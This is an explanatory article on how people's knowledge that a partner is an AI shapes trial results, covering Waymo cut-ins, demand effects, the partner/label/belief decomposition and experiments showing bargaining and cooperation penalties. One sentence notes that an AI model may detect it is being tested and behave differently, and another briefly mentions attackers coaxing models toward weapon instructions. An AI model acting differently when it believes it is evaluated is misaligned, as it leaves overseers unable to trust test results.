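# How people's knowledge that they face an AI affects trials of AI systems

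## Trials that depend on how people treat an AI

Many trials of artificial intelligence (AI) systems measure people's behavior as well as the system's. A negotiating program's earnings depend on the offers people make to it, and a self-driving car's safety depends partly on the drivers around it. Those people usually know, or can see, that they are dealing with an AI. If knowing this changes what they do, it also changes the result of the trial, even when the system behaves the same.

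Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several American cities, have conspicuous sensors that let other drivers recognise them. An Austin driver in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes going first at stop signs even when the Waymo has the right of way, because the car is sure to stop. Among such drivers, a self-driving car that keeps its distance and brakes early will have to brake for people pushing in more often than an equally careful human would.

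In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for this pattern in 25,906 nine-second recordings from Waymo's cars. They found 706 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 of one cutting in ahead of another human-driven vehicle nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the others. Most of the difference remained when they compared only cases at similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres). However, gaps under five metres were rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9.1% of cut-ins against 14.4%, which suggests that the drivers were not simply being reckless.

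Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Some drivers may deliberately exploit a car that they expect to yield. Others may have learned, correctly, that the car brakes reliably, and so feel safe leaving less room. As evidence of exploitation, they note that drivers cutting in front of the Waymo were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than it was, compared with 3.8 km/h faster for other vehicles. That evidence is weak, because a short gap is safer when the merging car is going faster and so already pulling away. The recordings also cannot separate the effect of knowing that the car is self-driving from the effect of its driving style. A Waymo both looks and drives differently from the cars around it, and a driver who never noticed the sensors might still respond to the smooth braking. Wilkins reports in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More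 Aggressively* that the company has made its cars more assertive, so drivers' beliefs about them may be out of date.

### What people contribute to a result

In these trials, a participant is anyone whose behaviour affects the result, whether or not they agreed to take part. The drivers around a Waymo are bystanders, but they count as participants because they create the situations the car has to handle.

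An opposing party, such as someone who bargains with a program or plays a game against it, affects the outcome more directly, because a program can't close a deal that the other side refuses. When the AI is a tool, such as software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, the user decides how much to rely on it, and the trial measures the doctor and the software together. When assessors grade a system's answers or choose the better of two texts, their judgments are the measurement. In security testing, attackers try to make a model misbehave, for example by coaxing it into giving instructions for a weapon. Their skill and patience determine how hard the test is, and a model may pass only because the attacker gave up early. One person can also fill two of these roles, as when a chatbot's user rates the conversation afterwards.

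People's reactions to an AI can undermine a trial's internal validity or its external validity. Internal validity is the soundness of a trial's conclusion about whether what the researchers varied caused the difference they saw. Suppose a company compares its self-driving car with human drivers on the same roads and finds that the car brakes hard more often. If the extra braking happened because people cut in on a car they recognised, the comparison lacks internal validity, and the company would be wrong to conclude that the software brakes too readily. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, places and times. The company might disguise its test car, record very little hard braking, and then put recognisable cars on the road, where other drivers treat them differently. The trial's result, though correct for the disguised car, would then be a poor guide to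 how often the recognisable cars brake hard.

### How a study changes the people in it

Researchers worried about participants' awareness long before they had AI systems to test. The oldest term for this concern is the Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour caused by knowing one is being studied. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, trace it to a telephone factory at Hawthorne, near Chicago, where output rose between 1924 and 1933 among workers whom managers supervised intensively as part of a research programme.

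In a modern example, hospital staff cleaned their hands more often when they could see someone watching. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, fitted an intensive care unit with dispensers that logged every use, then sent in an observer whom the staff could see. Staff cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions required by World Health Organization rules while the observer was present. Rahe and colleagues used the dispenser logs to estimate a rate of about 53% without the observer. (Their counts fall by a third, from 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the observer to 2.6 on other days, which would put the rate nearer 47%.) The rate dropped back as soon as the observer left. It also depended on who was watching. The observer in the study was a student, while a hygiene specialist whom the staff knew well had recorded 80 to 85% in the same unit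 over the years.

Effects of this size are not typical. McCambridge and colleagues found 19 studies designed to measure a Hawthorne effect, and 12 of them gave statistically significant evidence of one. In the pooled results, the odds of the behaviour in question were about 17% higher among people who were observed, questioned or otherwise aware of being studied. But the studies differed so much in what was done to participants that the reviewers distrusted the average. They also doubted that there is a single Hawthorne effect.

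An expectation effect, or placebo effect, is a change in an outcome caused by what a person expects a treatment or tool to do, as when a patient feels better after taking a sugar pill. The promise of help from an AI can have a similar effect. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which people clicked on targets under three conditions, using what they believed were different types of mouse. People expected to do better with the supposed AI mouse, but their results did not improve. Expectations can therefore distort a trial that asks people how useful a tool will be without affecting one that times them.

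Demand characteristics are cues in a study that lead participants to act as they think the researchers want. The psychologist Martin Orne made the concern famous in 1962. For example, a volunteer who tries a companionship chatbot may guess that the researchers hope it relieves loneliness, and so report feeling less lonely. This differs from the Hawthorne effect, in which the nurses needed to know only that someone was watching, because the volunteer also responds to a guess about what the researchers hope to find.

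### How large demand effects are

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, put the fear to a direct test. They repeated five published experiments from political science in online surveys with more than 12,000 respondents, and told a random share of the respondents beforehand what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment people chose between news items from different outlets, and the hypothesis was that they would prefer outlets friendly to their own party. If respondents like to help, the original effect should be larger among those who know the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson therefore estimated a difference between two differences:

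demand effect = (treatment − control, hypothesis revealed) − (treatment − control, hypothesis not revealed)

Mummolo and Peterson found that telling respondents an experiment's hypothesis had, on average, no effect they could distinguish from zero. Giving some respondents the opposite hypothesis, with a plausible reason, made no difference either. The researchers then offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus enlarged one experiment's effect by 14 percentage points and another's by about five. It had no detectable effect among respondents from the survey firm Qualtrics. Mummolo and Peterson also worked out a pessimistic case, which assumes that any larger effect among people who are good at guessing hypotheses comes entirely from a wish to please. That would inflate a typical effect from about 18 points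 to 21.

Later work mostly agrees. One experiment in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) used a dictator game, in which a person divides a dollar with a stranger. The researchers told one group that they expected generosity and told the other group nothing. Later, 57% of the first group named generosity as the hypothesis, compared with 14% of the second. The first group gave 35 cents on average and the second gave 32, a difference well within chance. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) puts the likely limit on demand effects across 11 tasks at 0.13 standard deviations on average, which is small compared with the ordinary variation between people. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence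 and concludes that good design normally deals with the problem.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues. The average effect is a modest 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, but the effect in a new study might fall anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89. People go along with the researchers a good deal in some settings and push back in others, so the small average is a poor guide to the effect in a single trial of a new kind.

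### Knowing about the AI and knowing about the study

All of this evidence concerns people who know something about a study. Knowing that one faces an AI is a separate matter, and either kind of knowledge can occur without the other. The nurses in the intensive care unit knew about the observer, but no AI was involved. A volunteer who chats with a hidden AI and takes it for a human knows about the study but not about the AI. The Austin driver knew about the AI but not about any study. *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case on an American freeway. The researchers drove one vehicle along a fixed route, making it look like an ordinary car on some trips and a self-driving one on others, and recorded what the traffic around it did. The other drivers had not joined a study, but on some trips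 they had reason to think a self-driving vehicle was nearby.

An experiment can also keep participants' awareness of being studied constant and vary only what they are told about an AI. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces with help from a chatbot. All of them knew they were in a study, and about half also read a notice that an AI detection tool would scan their work. A separate group of 251 judges then compared pieces in pairs and picked the one "written by a human", without knowing that every writer had used the chatbot. They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. Tabach's significance test treats the 1,999 choices as independent, but they all involve the same 41 texts by 21 people, so a few writers with a natural style could account for the result. The design is more useful than the 54% figure because both groups felt equally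 studied, so a real difference between them would have to come from the warning.

People's awareness of being in a study and their awareness of facing an AI require different remedies. Observing people in ordinary life removes their awareness of a study, but they can still react to the AI. Hiding the AI from volunteers, a form of blinding, prevents that reaction while leaving them aware that they are being studied.

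It also explains why the reassuring findings on demand effects do not settle whether people act differently in live dealings when they know they face an AI. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether people change their answers to suit a hypothesis. A person may offer a bargaining program less money than they would offer a human simply because they believe a program has no use for money, without thinking about the researchers. That reaction would remain in full even if demand effects were zero.

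An online survey is an unlikely place to find even demand effects proper. Mummolo and Peterson note that theorists expect them least in automated studies, because no researcher is present to give cues away. Many of their respondents could not pick out the hypothesis minutes after reading it. Woodley and colleagues suggest that participants may ignore what they learn because they are anonymous, have little at stake and have no rapport with the experimenter. They also point out that earlier studies found consistent demand effects only in small samples of students who were tested in person and given pronounced cues. A volunteer who spends half an hour talking to a chatbot in a laboratory, with a researcher in the next room, is closer to those students than to someone completing a survey at home. The evidence on behaviour outside the laboratory is even thinner. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics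 on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, a systematic review, found no high-quality experiments.

An AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. This problem is separate from how participants react to an AI, and hiding the AI from them does not help solve it.

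## Separating the partner, the label and the belief

A trial that compares people facing a known AI with people facing a known human changes both what the participants face and what they have heard about it. The Waymo recordings have the same flaw. Three terms help separate these things. The partner is the human or AI that a participant actually deals with. The label is what the participant hears or sees about whether the partner is an AI, and it may be false. A true label saying that the partner is an AI is a disclosure. The belief is what the participant thinks the partner is.

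Researchers can choose the partner and the label, but not what the participant believes. *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* (Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 92 women who texted with a program that taught them about heart attacks. The program's opening message gave its name as HeartBot but did not mention AI. In a later survey, 31 of the women said they had been texting a human. People can also reject a label they are given. For example, someone told that the partner is human may still suspect it is a program.

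### Four combinations of partner and label

Y(partner, label) is the average outcome when participants deal with a given partner under a given label. Y(AI, human), for example, is the average outcome for people who deal with an AI that the researchers present as a human. Two partners and two labels make four combinations, or cells, and the table gives an invented cooperation rate for each in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

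| | Label says "human" | Label says "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | Y(human, human) = 45% | Y(human, AI) = 38% |
| AI partner | Y(AI, human) = 52% | Y(AI, AI) = 42% |

The partner effect is the change in the outcome when the partner changes from human to AI and the label stays the same. The label effect is the change when only the label changes and the partner's behaviour stays the same. The usual comparison, a disclosed AI against a known human, is the sum of the two:

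Y(AI, AI) − Y(human, human) = [Y(AI, human) − Y(human, human)] + [Y(AI, AI) − Y(AI, human)]

The first bracket is the partner effect and the second is the label effect. With the invented rates, the partner effect is +7 points and the label effect is −10, which gives a total of −3. A developer who ran only the usual comparison would see a shortfall of three points and might try to make the program more cooperative, even though the program already draws more cooperation than a human does and the label accounts for the shortfall.

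For the same reason, equal results for a disclosed AI and a known human do not show that people ignore the label. In the laboratory experiment in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated no less with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 than with another participant. The paper therefore reports no evidence of a machine penalty, the finding that people often cooperate less with, or offer less to, a partner labelled as an AI. But GPT-5.2 opened cooperatively and rarely defected first, which may have offset a negative effect of the label, and none of the four treatments changed only the label. The paper also finds that participants tended to reciprocate with a human but to cooperate unconditionally with the AI. This difference is hard to interpret because a partner that seldom defects gives people few occasions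 to retaliate.

The −3 can also be split by going through the other corner of the table, from a known human to a human presented as an AI and then to a disclosed AI. This gives a label effect of −7 and a partner effect of +4. Both splits are correct, and they differ because, in this example, the AI label lowers an AI's score by ten points and a human's by only seven. Statisticians call this an interaction between partner and label. Anyone who wants to know how disclosure affects a particular AI can leave out the humans presented as AIs, but finding out whether the effect is peculiar to AIs requires all four cells.

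Medical researchers have long used the same layout, which they call the "balanced placebo design". In *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) gave volunteers four painful injections of salt water in the jaw. Two contained the painkiller lidocaine, and the investigator announced a painkiller before two, once truthfully and once falsely. From their averages, unannounced lidocaine reduced pain by about 4,650 units (combining intensity and duration), while announced lidocaine reduced it by only about 3,830 units more than the announcement alone did. The evidence for this difference is thin (p = 0.049, with 46 people completing the study), and Lund and colleagues note that it could partly reflect a limit on how much pain there was to remove. Still, it bears on ordinary drug trials, which subtract the placebo group's result from the drug group's.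 *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* explains that this subtraction gives the wrong drug effect if the drug works differently in people who believe they are taking it.

The design also has an ethical drawback. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out that researchers must deceive participants in two of the four cells. In AI trials, these are the people who meet an AI presented as a human and those who meet a human presented as an AI.

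### Bots and humans under true and false labels

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested all four combinations of partner and label in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). They recruited 698 people on Mechanical Turk, and each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Of the 350 who played with another human, 170 were told the truth and 180 were told they were playing with a bot. Of the 348 who played with a bot, 188 were told the truth and 160 were told they were playing with a human.

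The bot ran S++, a 2014 learning algorithm for repeated games, rather than a language model. S++ rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers collected their data between December 2017 and January 2018.

Participants cooperated in 46% of decisions with bots and 41% with humans, averaged over both labels. The gap grew during the game because cooperation between humans declined while cooperation with bots stayed steady. Bots presented as human received more cooperation than real humans did. Disclosing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. Disclosed bots received less cooperation than known humans for much of the game, and caught up late only because cooperation between humans had declined.

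Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues then looked for a remedy that didn't involve deception. They told another 190 people that they were playing with a bot, and that the data suggested people did better when they treated it like a human. These participants behaved essentially like those given the bot label without the advice.

The researchers attribute the label effect to a prejudice that people bring to the game. In the first round, however, the label made no detectable difference, so participants did not clearly start out colder towards bots. A difference appeared in the second and third rounds, even among people whose partners had made the same moves.

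The experiment leaves some doubt about whether the ten-point loss is specific to bots. The main statistical model includes the partner, the label and how the effect of each changes over the rounds, but no term for the combination of partner and label. Partner assignment was also not strictly random. According to the paper's reporting form, the first two people to sign up played each other, the third played a bot, and the pattern then repeated. That pattern alone would pair twice as many people with humans as with bots, but the groups were nearly equal, so the description must be incomplete.

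The label effect is supposed to hold the partner's behaviour constant, but the bot learns, so its moves changed even though its program did not. S++ updates an expected payoff as it plays, and becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation when that payoff falls. The expected payoff fell further when participants knew that they faced a bot, because they defected more. The ten points therefore include the bot's response to those extra defections as well as the participants' response to the label. That total is the useful number for someone deciding whether to deploy a disclosed bot, but a psychologist who wants only the human reaction needs a partner whose moves do not depend on the participant's.

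In the first study of *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025), 2,053 American adults played ten rounds with a programmed partner that the researchers presented as either a bot or a human. Some partners always cooperated, some always defected, some moved at random and some copied the participant's last move. With the strategy held constant, the odds that a participant cooperated were about a third as high under the bot label as under the human label (odds ratio 0.35). But the label effect depended on the partner's behaviour. With a partner that always cooperated, the gap widened over time, which fits the idea that people are more willing to exploit a generous bot than a generous human. With a partner that always defected, the gap had closed by the third round, and by the seventh people were cooperating more with the supposed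 bot. A label effect measured with one partner may therefore not predict the effect with a partner that behaves differently.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) also used the four-cell design, with a language model, in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They asked German students eight personal questions online and showed them a partner's answer after each one. They had collected the answers in advance, some from real students and some from Google's PaLM 2 writing as six invented students. The same answers could therefore appear under either label, and nothing the participants wrote could change them. Afterwards, the participants rated how close they felt to the partner on a nine-point scale.

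When answers were labelled as human, those written by humans averaged 3.85 and those written by the AI averaged 4.48. The paper's other averages imply that both kinds averaged about 3.7 when labelled as AI. The usual comparison, between a disclosed AI and a known human, would have shown a gap of only about 0.1, because the partner effect (+0.63) and the label effect (about −0.74) nearly cancel.

The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The AI label seems to have lowered scores by about 0.7 points for the AI's answers and under 0.2 for the human answers, but the difference between those drops was not significant (p = 0.155). The evidence is stronger for the overall label effect, a drop from 4.17 to 3.72 averaged over both partners. People also wrote less to a partner labelled as AI, averaging 182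 words compared with 198 for one labelled as human.

### When people do not believe the label

These experiments measure the effects of labels, not of beliefs. After their game, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues asked participants to recall what they had heard about their partner. They excluded ten people who could not, along with those people's partners. But participants who remembered what they had heard may not have believed it.

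If a label shifts the beliefs of only some people, its average effect understates what the belief does to those people. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an AI label lowers cooperation by 10 points. Of the people who receive it, 90% believe that they face an AI. Of those who receive the human label, 30% believe so anyway. The label has then changed the beliefs of 60% of participants. If it makes no difference to the other 40%, the whole drop must come from that 60%, and their cooperation must have fallen by more than the average:

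effect of belief = difference in outcome ÷ difference in the share who believe = 10 ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 16.7 points

Statisticians call this an instrumental-variable estimate. Besides random assignment, it requires two conditions, which Nakamura and Imai (2026) set out in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*. The first, monotonicity, is that the label never moves anyone's belief away from what it says. A participant who becomes suspicious only because the instructions insist that the partner is human would violate this condition. The second, the exclusion restriction, is that the label affects the outcome only through belief. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) raises emotional reactions as a practical concern. For instance, if the word "robot" puts people in a bad mood, they may cooperate less regardless of what they think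 the partner is. Even when both conditions hold, the 16.7 points apply only to the people whose belief the label changed.

The correction can be large. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom received a description of a political campaign's attempt to contact voters, which named either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. In a later check of people's beliefs, 95 to 98% of the chatbot group gave the answer that matched the description, but only 61 to 65% of the human group did. If everyone else in the human group took the campaigner for an AI, the correction would multiply the label effects by about 1.6 to 1.8.

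The estimate also depends heavily on an accurate measure of belief. In the invented example, if a fifth of participants answer the belief question at random, the measured shares become 82% and 34% instead of 90% and 30%, and the estimate rises from 16.7 points to 20.8, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Nakamura and Imai propose asking at least three separate questions whose errors are unrelated and using the pattern of agreement to estimate how many people the treatment reached. When they reanalysed an experiment that gave people tips on spotting false news, their estimates of the effect on people who took in the tips were smaller than the conventional instrumental-variable estimates but larger than the simple difference between the groups.

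Excluding many participants because they did not believe the label makes the groups no longer comparable. Suppose that suspicious people cooperate less with everyone. Excluding the 30% who disbelieve a human label removes many of them from that group, while excluding the 10% who disbelieve an AI label removes a smaller and different set from the other. The human label would then seem to raise cooperation even if it had no effect. Kleinert and colleagues excluded six participants who doubted that they were in a live exchange, too few to matter much.

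### A label that worked without belief

*Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, by Warren-Smith, Laban, Pacheco and Cross, describes an experiment that casts particular doubt on the exclusion restriction. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that 22 adults talked with two identical chatbots in random order about topics such as work, health and personal goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. People wrote more to Sam, found the conversation more comforting and attributed more of a mind to Sam. Yet most of them suspected that both were chatbots. Laban told Dolan that the framing had caused the effect, not a belief that the chatbot was human.

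The correction for disbelief gives implausible results here. Suppose that people wrote 20 more words to Sam on average and that two of the 22 believed in him. (Both figures are invented.) Dividing 20 by 2/22 gives 220 extra words per believer. It is much more likely that people who did not believe the introduction also wrote more.

This could happen because the introductions differed in more than the words "human" and "chatbot". One partner had a first name and a job, while the other had a serial number, and people may answer a named research assistant more fully out of habit or politeness. Demand characteristics could also explain it. Everyone met both partners, so the contrast was easy to notice, and a participant could guess that the researchers expected more openness with Sam.

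Belief may still have had an effect, because it comes in degrees. Someone who is 80% sure that Sam is a chatbot will count as a disbeliever on a yes-or-no question but may write politely in case Sam is real. The correction assumes the label had no effect on that person and attributes the extra words to the few full believers, which makes the effect of belief look too large. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it had only 22 people and Laban himself describes the effects as not dramatic. It does give a reason to report the uncorrected label effect first, because the correction relies on an assumption about how the label works and can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

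### Asking people what they think they faced

How many people seem to doubt a label depends a good deal on how researchers ask. *Compensate a little, but punish a lot* looked for suspicion in participants' open comments and found it in 12 of 198 (6.1%). That count misses anyone who had doubts but did not mention them. *The Social Learning-Generosity (SL-Gen) Task* (Delattre, Dale-Evans and colleagues, 2026) asked more directly, after 553 young people had played an investment game with programmed partners presented as earlier participants. On a belief scale from −10 to +10, the average answer was −1.10, close to the midpoint, but the standard deviation was 6.35, so many people were far from undecided. In their written answers, 10.5% mentioned AI or bots and 15.7% said that the partners were programmed.

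A forced choice has a different weakness, which is that people with no idea have to guess. Suzuki and colleagues offered the women in the HeartBot study only "human" or "artificial agent". If 30 women knew they had talked to an artificial agent and the other 62 guessed at random, they would, on average, give the same 31 "human" answers. The survey also came four to six weeks after a conversation that lasted 13 minutes on average, so some of the women may have remembered little of it.

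A confidence rating helps separate guesses from firm beliefs. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people spent 50 rounds describing abstract figures to each other or to GPT-5. The instructions gave no label and used only the word "partner". At the end, participants said whether they thought their partner was human or an AI, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and gave their reasons.

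Researchers can also question participants in steps. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, an experiment on eyewitnesses, the researchers first asked participants whether they had noticed anything strange. They then explained that the study had a manipulated condition and an ordinary one, and asked participants which they had been in. The first question misses people who noticed something but are reluctant to say so. The second reveals that there was a manipulation, so some people will claim to have noticed it when they have only just heard about it. The two results are best reported separately, since the true share of people who noticed probably lies between them.

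The hardest part of measuring belief is deciding when to ask. Asking participants halfway through a game whether their partner might be an AI suggests to them that it might be. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, argue that such questions are themselves interventions, which can strengthen, cancel or alter the effect under study. In one experiment they cite, sadness lowered people's ratings of their lives in general, but not if the researchers had first asked about their feelings. Waiting until the end avoids this, but by then the answer partly reflects how the partner behaved. For example, someone whose partner defected all game may decide that it must have been a program.

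Harrell and Traeger's experiment shows how awkward the choice can be. After ten rounds with the programmed partner, participants played with a real person, and those who had first faced a supposed bot cooperated less with that person too. Harrell and Traeger conclude that dealing with a bot makes people less cooperative towards humans. But these participants may instead have suspected that their next partner was also a bot. The researchers asked about belief only at the end. Asking between the two games might have settled which explanation was right, but it might also have made participants suspect a bot when they otherwise wouldn't have.

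Hauser and colleagues recommend testing a manipulation on separate people beforehand. Asking a pilot group whether they believe a label does not affect the main trial. Researchers can also ask a random half of the participants early and see whether that half behaves differently. In either case, it helps to ask everyone, including people who face a human under a true label. Some of them will also say "AI", and researchers need that baseline to tell how much of the suspicion in the other groups comes from the deception. A blinding index summarises these guesses in a single number.

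## Bargaining and cooperation with a partner labelled as an AI

An AI label can cost a negotiating program money because the other side may refuse to deal with it or may offer it worse terms. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) measured both effects in a three-player game in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*.

In each of ten rounds, the three players had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two of them could close a deal by agreeing on a division and holding it for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and steadily lost value. Each player saw a "Human" or "AI" label on both opponents but did not know their own. Each group kept the same members and labels throughout, and every player was in fact human. The final sample was 2,234 people in the United States.

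In groups with both labels, players labelled human earned an average of 87.9 pence a round, while those labelled AI earned 72.5 pence, about 18% less. Players did not know their own labels, so the gap must come from how other players treated them.

Players labelled AI had a share in the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human. When they did have a share, they received 87.3 pence on average, compared with 99.6. A short calculation shows how much each difference contributes, using the average of the two groups for whichever quantity is held fixed:

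worse terms = average inclusion rate × difference in payoff = 0.859 × 12.3p ≈ 10.6p

exclusion = average payoff when included × difference in inclusion rate = 93.5p × 0.047 ≈ 4.4p

This matches the split that Godazgar and colleagues report, with 71% of the gap due to worse terms and 29% due to exclusion. A company that only counted how many deals its program closed would miss most of the loss. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, which Godazgar and colleagues cite, women earned less than men, but mostly because other players left them out of deals.

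Players who faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI opened a round by offering about 3.3 points to the human and about 2.5 to the AI. Even in deals that all three players accepted, those labelled AI earned an estimated 11.7 pence less than those labelled human. The gap changed little over the ten rounds.

### The penalty with a real AI

Godazgar and colleagues measured the effect of the label alone, but only with human partners. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) used a real AI, ChatGPT, in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. Of their 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five short games in pairs and the rest tried to tell human decisions from ChatGPT's. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one of the players, who still received the money when it did.

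In the groups where the AI's involvement was disclosed, the other member of the pair made two choices in each game, one for if the person decided and one for if ChatGPT did. These participants made both choices in advance, so ChatGPT's actual moves could not affect the difference between the two choices.

| Game | Measure | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: hand over money and hope for a return | Share who trusted | 74% | 62% |
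| Prisoner's dilemma | Share who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperation pays best, but only if both cooperate | Share who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: both gain by picking the same option | Share who picked the most common option | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: propose a split that the other can refuse | Average offer | 4.81 | 4.53 |

In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), Dvorak and colleagues estimated that these choices lowered the average expected payoff by 6%. The loss ranged from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game.

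Other participants knew that ChatGPT might be deciding but not whether it was. They scored 0.71 on an index that combines all five games and gives higher values to choices that raise payoffs, compared with 0.69 towards a known human and 0.65 towards a known AI. Uncertainty therefore did not lower scores, although these participants expected others to hand decisions to ChatGPT fairly often.

A difference in procedure may explain part of this. People who didn't know who was deciding made one choice per game, while the others made two side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two cases differently. Godazgar and colleagues' data suggest that the penalty exists without such a contrast but is larger with it. Their players offered an AI about 0.8 points less than a human when they faced one of each. When both opponents had the same label, players facing AIs still offered about 0.5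 points less than players facing humans.

A smaller experiment shows the penalty in live bargaining with a recent model. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people, mostly students, divide 100 points over ten rounds in an Osaka laboratory. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. Each refusal cut the value of the points to 60% of its previous level for the first player and 40% for the second.

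People opened with an average offer of 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They proposed an even split in 27 of 130 openings to humans and 9 of 130 to the AI. The partner differed as well as the label, so participants could have learned over the rounds to offer GPT-5.4 less if it had accepted low offers more often than people did. But it accepted 83% of offers below half, and human opponents accepted 85%.

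Despite this penalty, people accepted low offers from an AI about as readily as from humans. Fu and colleagues' participants accepted 86.0% of the AI's offers below half and 85.3% of such offers from humans. In Dvorak and colleagues' ultimatum game, the lowest offer that people would accept was 4.17 from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a human.

### Doubting the partner or exploiting it

People might cooperate less with an AI because they expect it not to cooperate, or because they take advantage of the cooperation they expect from it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments designed to separate these explanations, mainly by asking participants to predict their partner's choice as well as make their own.

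In their trust game, the first player could end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player could then give both of them 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The researchers described the AI as a system in development that would reason much like people do, and it cooperated at the same rates as human participants had.

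As first players, people trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a human (78% and 74%). As second players, 75% rewarded a human's trust, but only 34% rewarded the AI's. Low expectations cannot explain this drop, because the second player already knew that the partner had cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, where players choose at the same time, people who predicted that their partner would cooperate cooperated 71% of the time with a human and 54% with an AI. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe such a pattern as unequal obligations, in which people expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less bound to cooperate in return.

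A wish to beat the machine could produce the same behaviour, so Karpus and colleagues also used a stag hunt. In their version, two players who cooperate earn 100 points each, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 50 and leaves the partner with nothing. Someone who mainly wanted to beat the AI would give up the extra 50 points and defect. The cooperation rate was 80% with the AI and 86% with humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Karpus and colleagues conclude that competitiveness is not the main cause.

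However, Dvorak and colleagues also found a six-point difference in their own stag hunt, and with about 1,900 people instead of 205, theirs was clearly not due to chance. A selfish player has reason to defect in a stag hunt only if the partner may not cooperate, so the drop in cooperation suggests that people had some doubt about the AI. Nobody gains in the coordination game by failing to match, so people who moved away from the most common option there were probably also unsure what ChatGPT would pick. In a questionnaire, participants rated the AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people.

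Doubt and exploitation therefore both seem to contribute, and their balance seems to depend on the game and on how researchers describe the AI. Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI was being developed to reason much as people do, which may have reassured them. Dvorak and colleagues' participants faced ChatGPT, which many already had opinions about.

A label's effect can also be hidden if it strengthens one of the two motives and weakens the other. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people play prisoner's dilemmas with partners labelled as humans or bots, and sorted each defection by what the player predicted the partner would do. A player who defects while expecting cooperation is exploiting the partner, while one who expects defection may only be protecting themselves.

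People cooperated at almost the same rate with humans (52%) and with AI (49%), so a trial that recorded only the cooperation rate would have shown almost no reaction to the label. But exploitation, meaning defection by people who expected their partner to cooperate, accounted for 29.5% of defections against humans and 40.6% of defections against AI. As a share of all choices, exploitation was about 14% with humans and 21% with AI, while defection by people who expected defection was about 34% with humans and 30% with AI.

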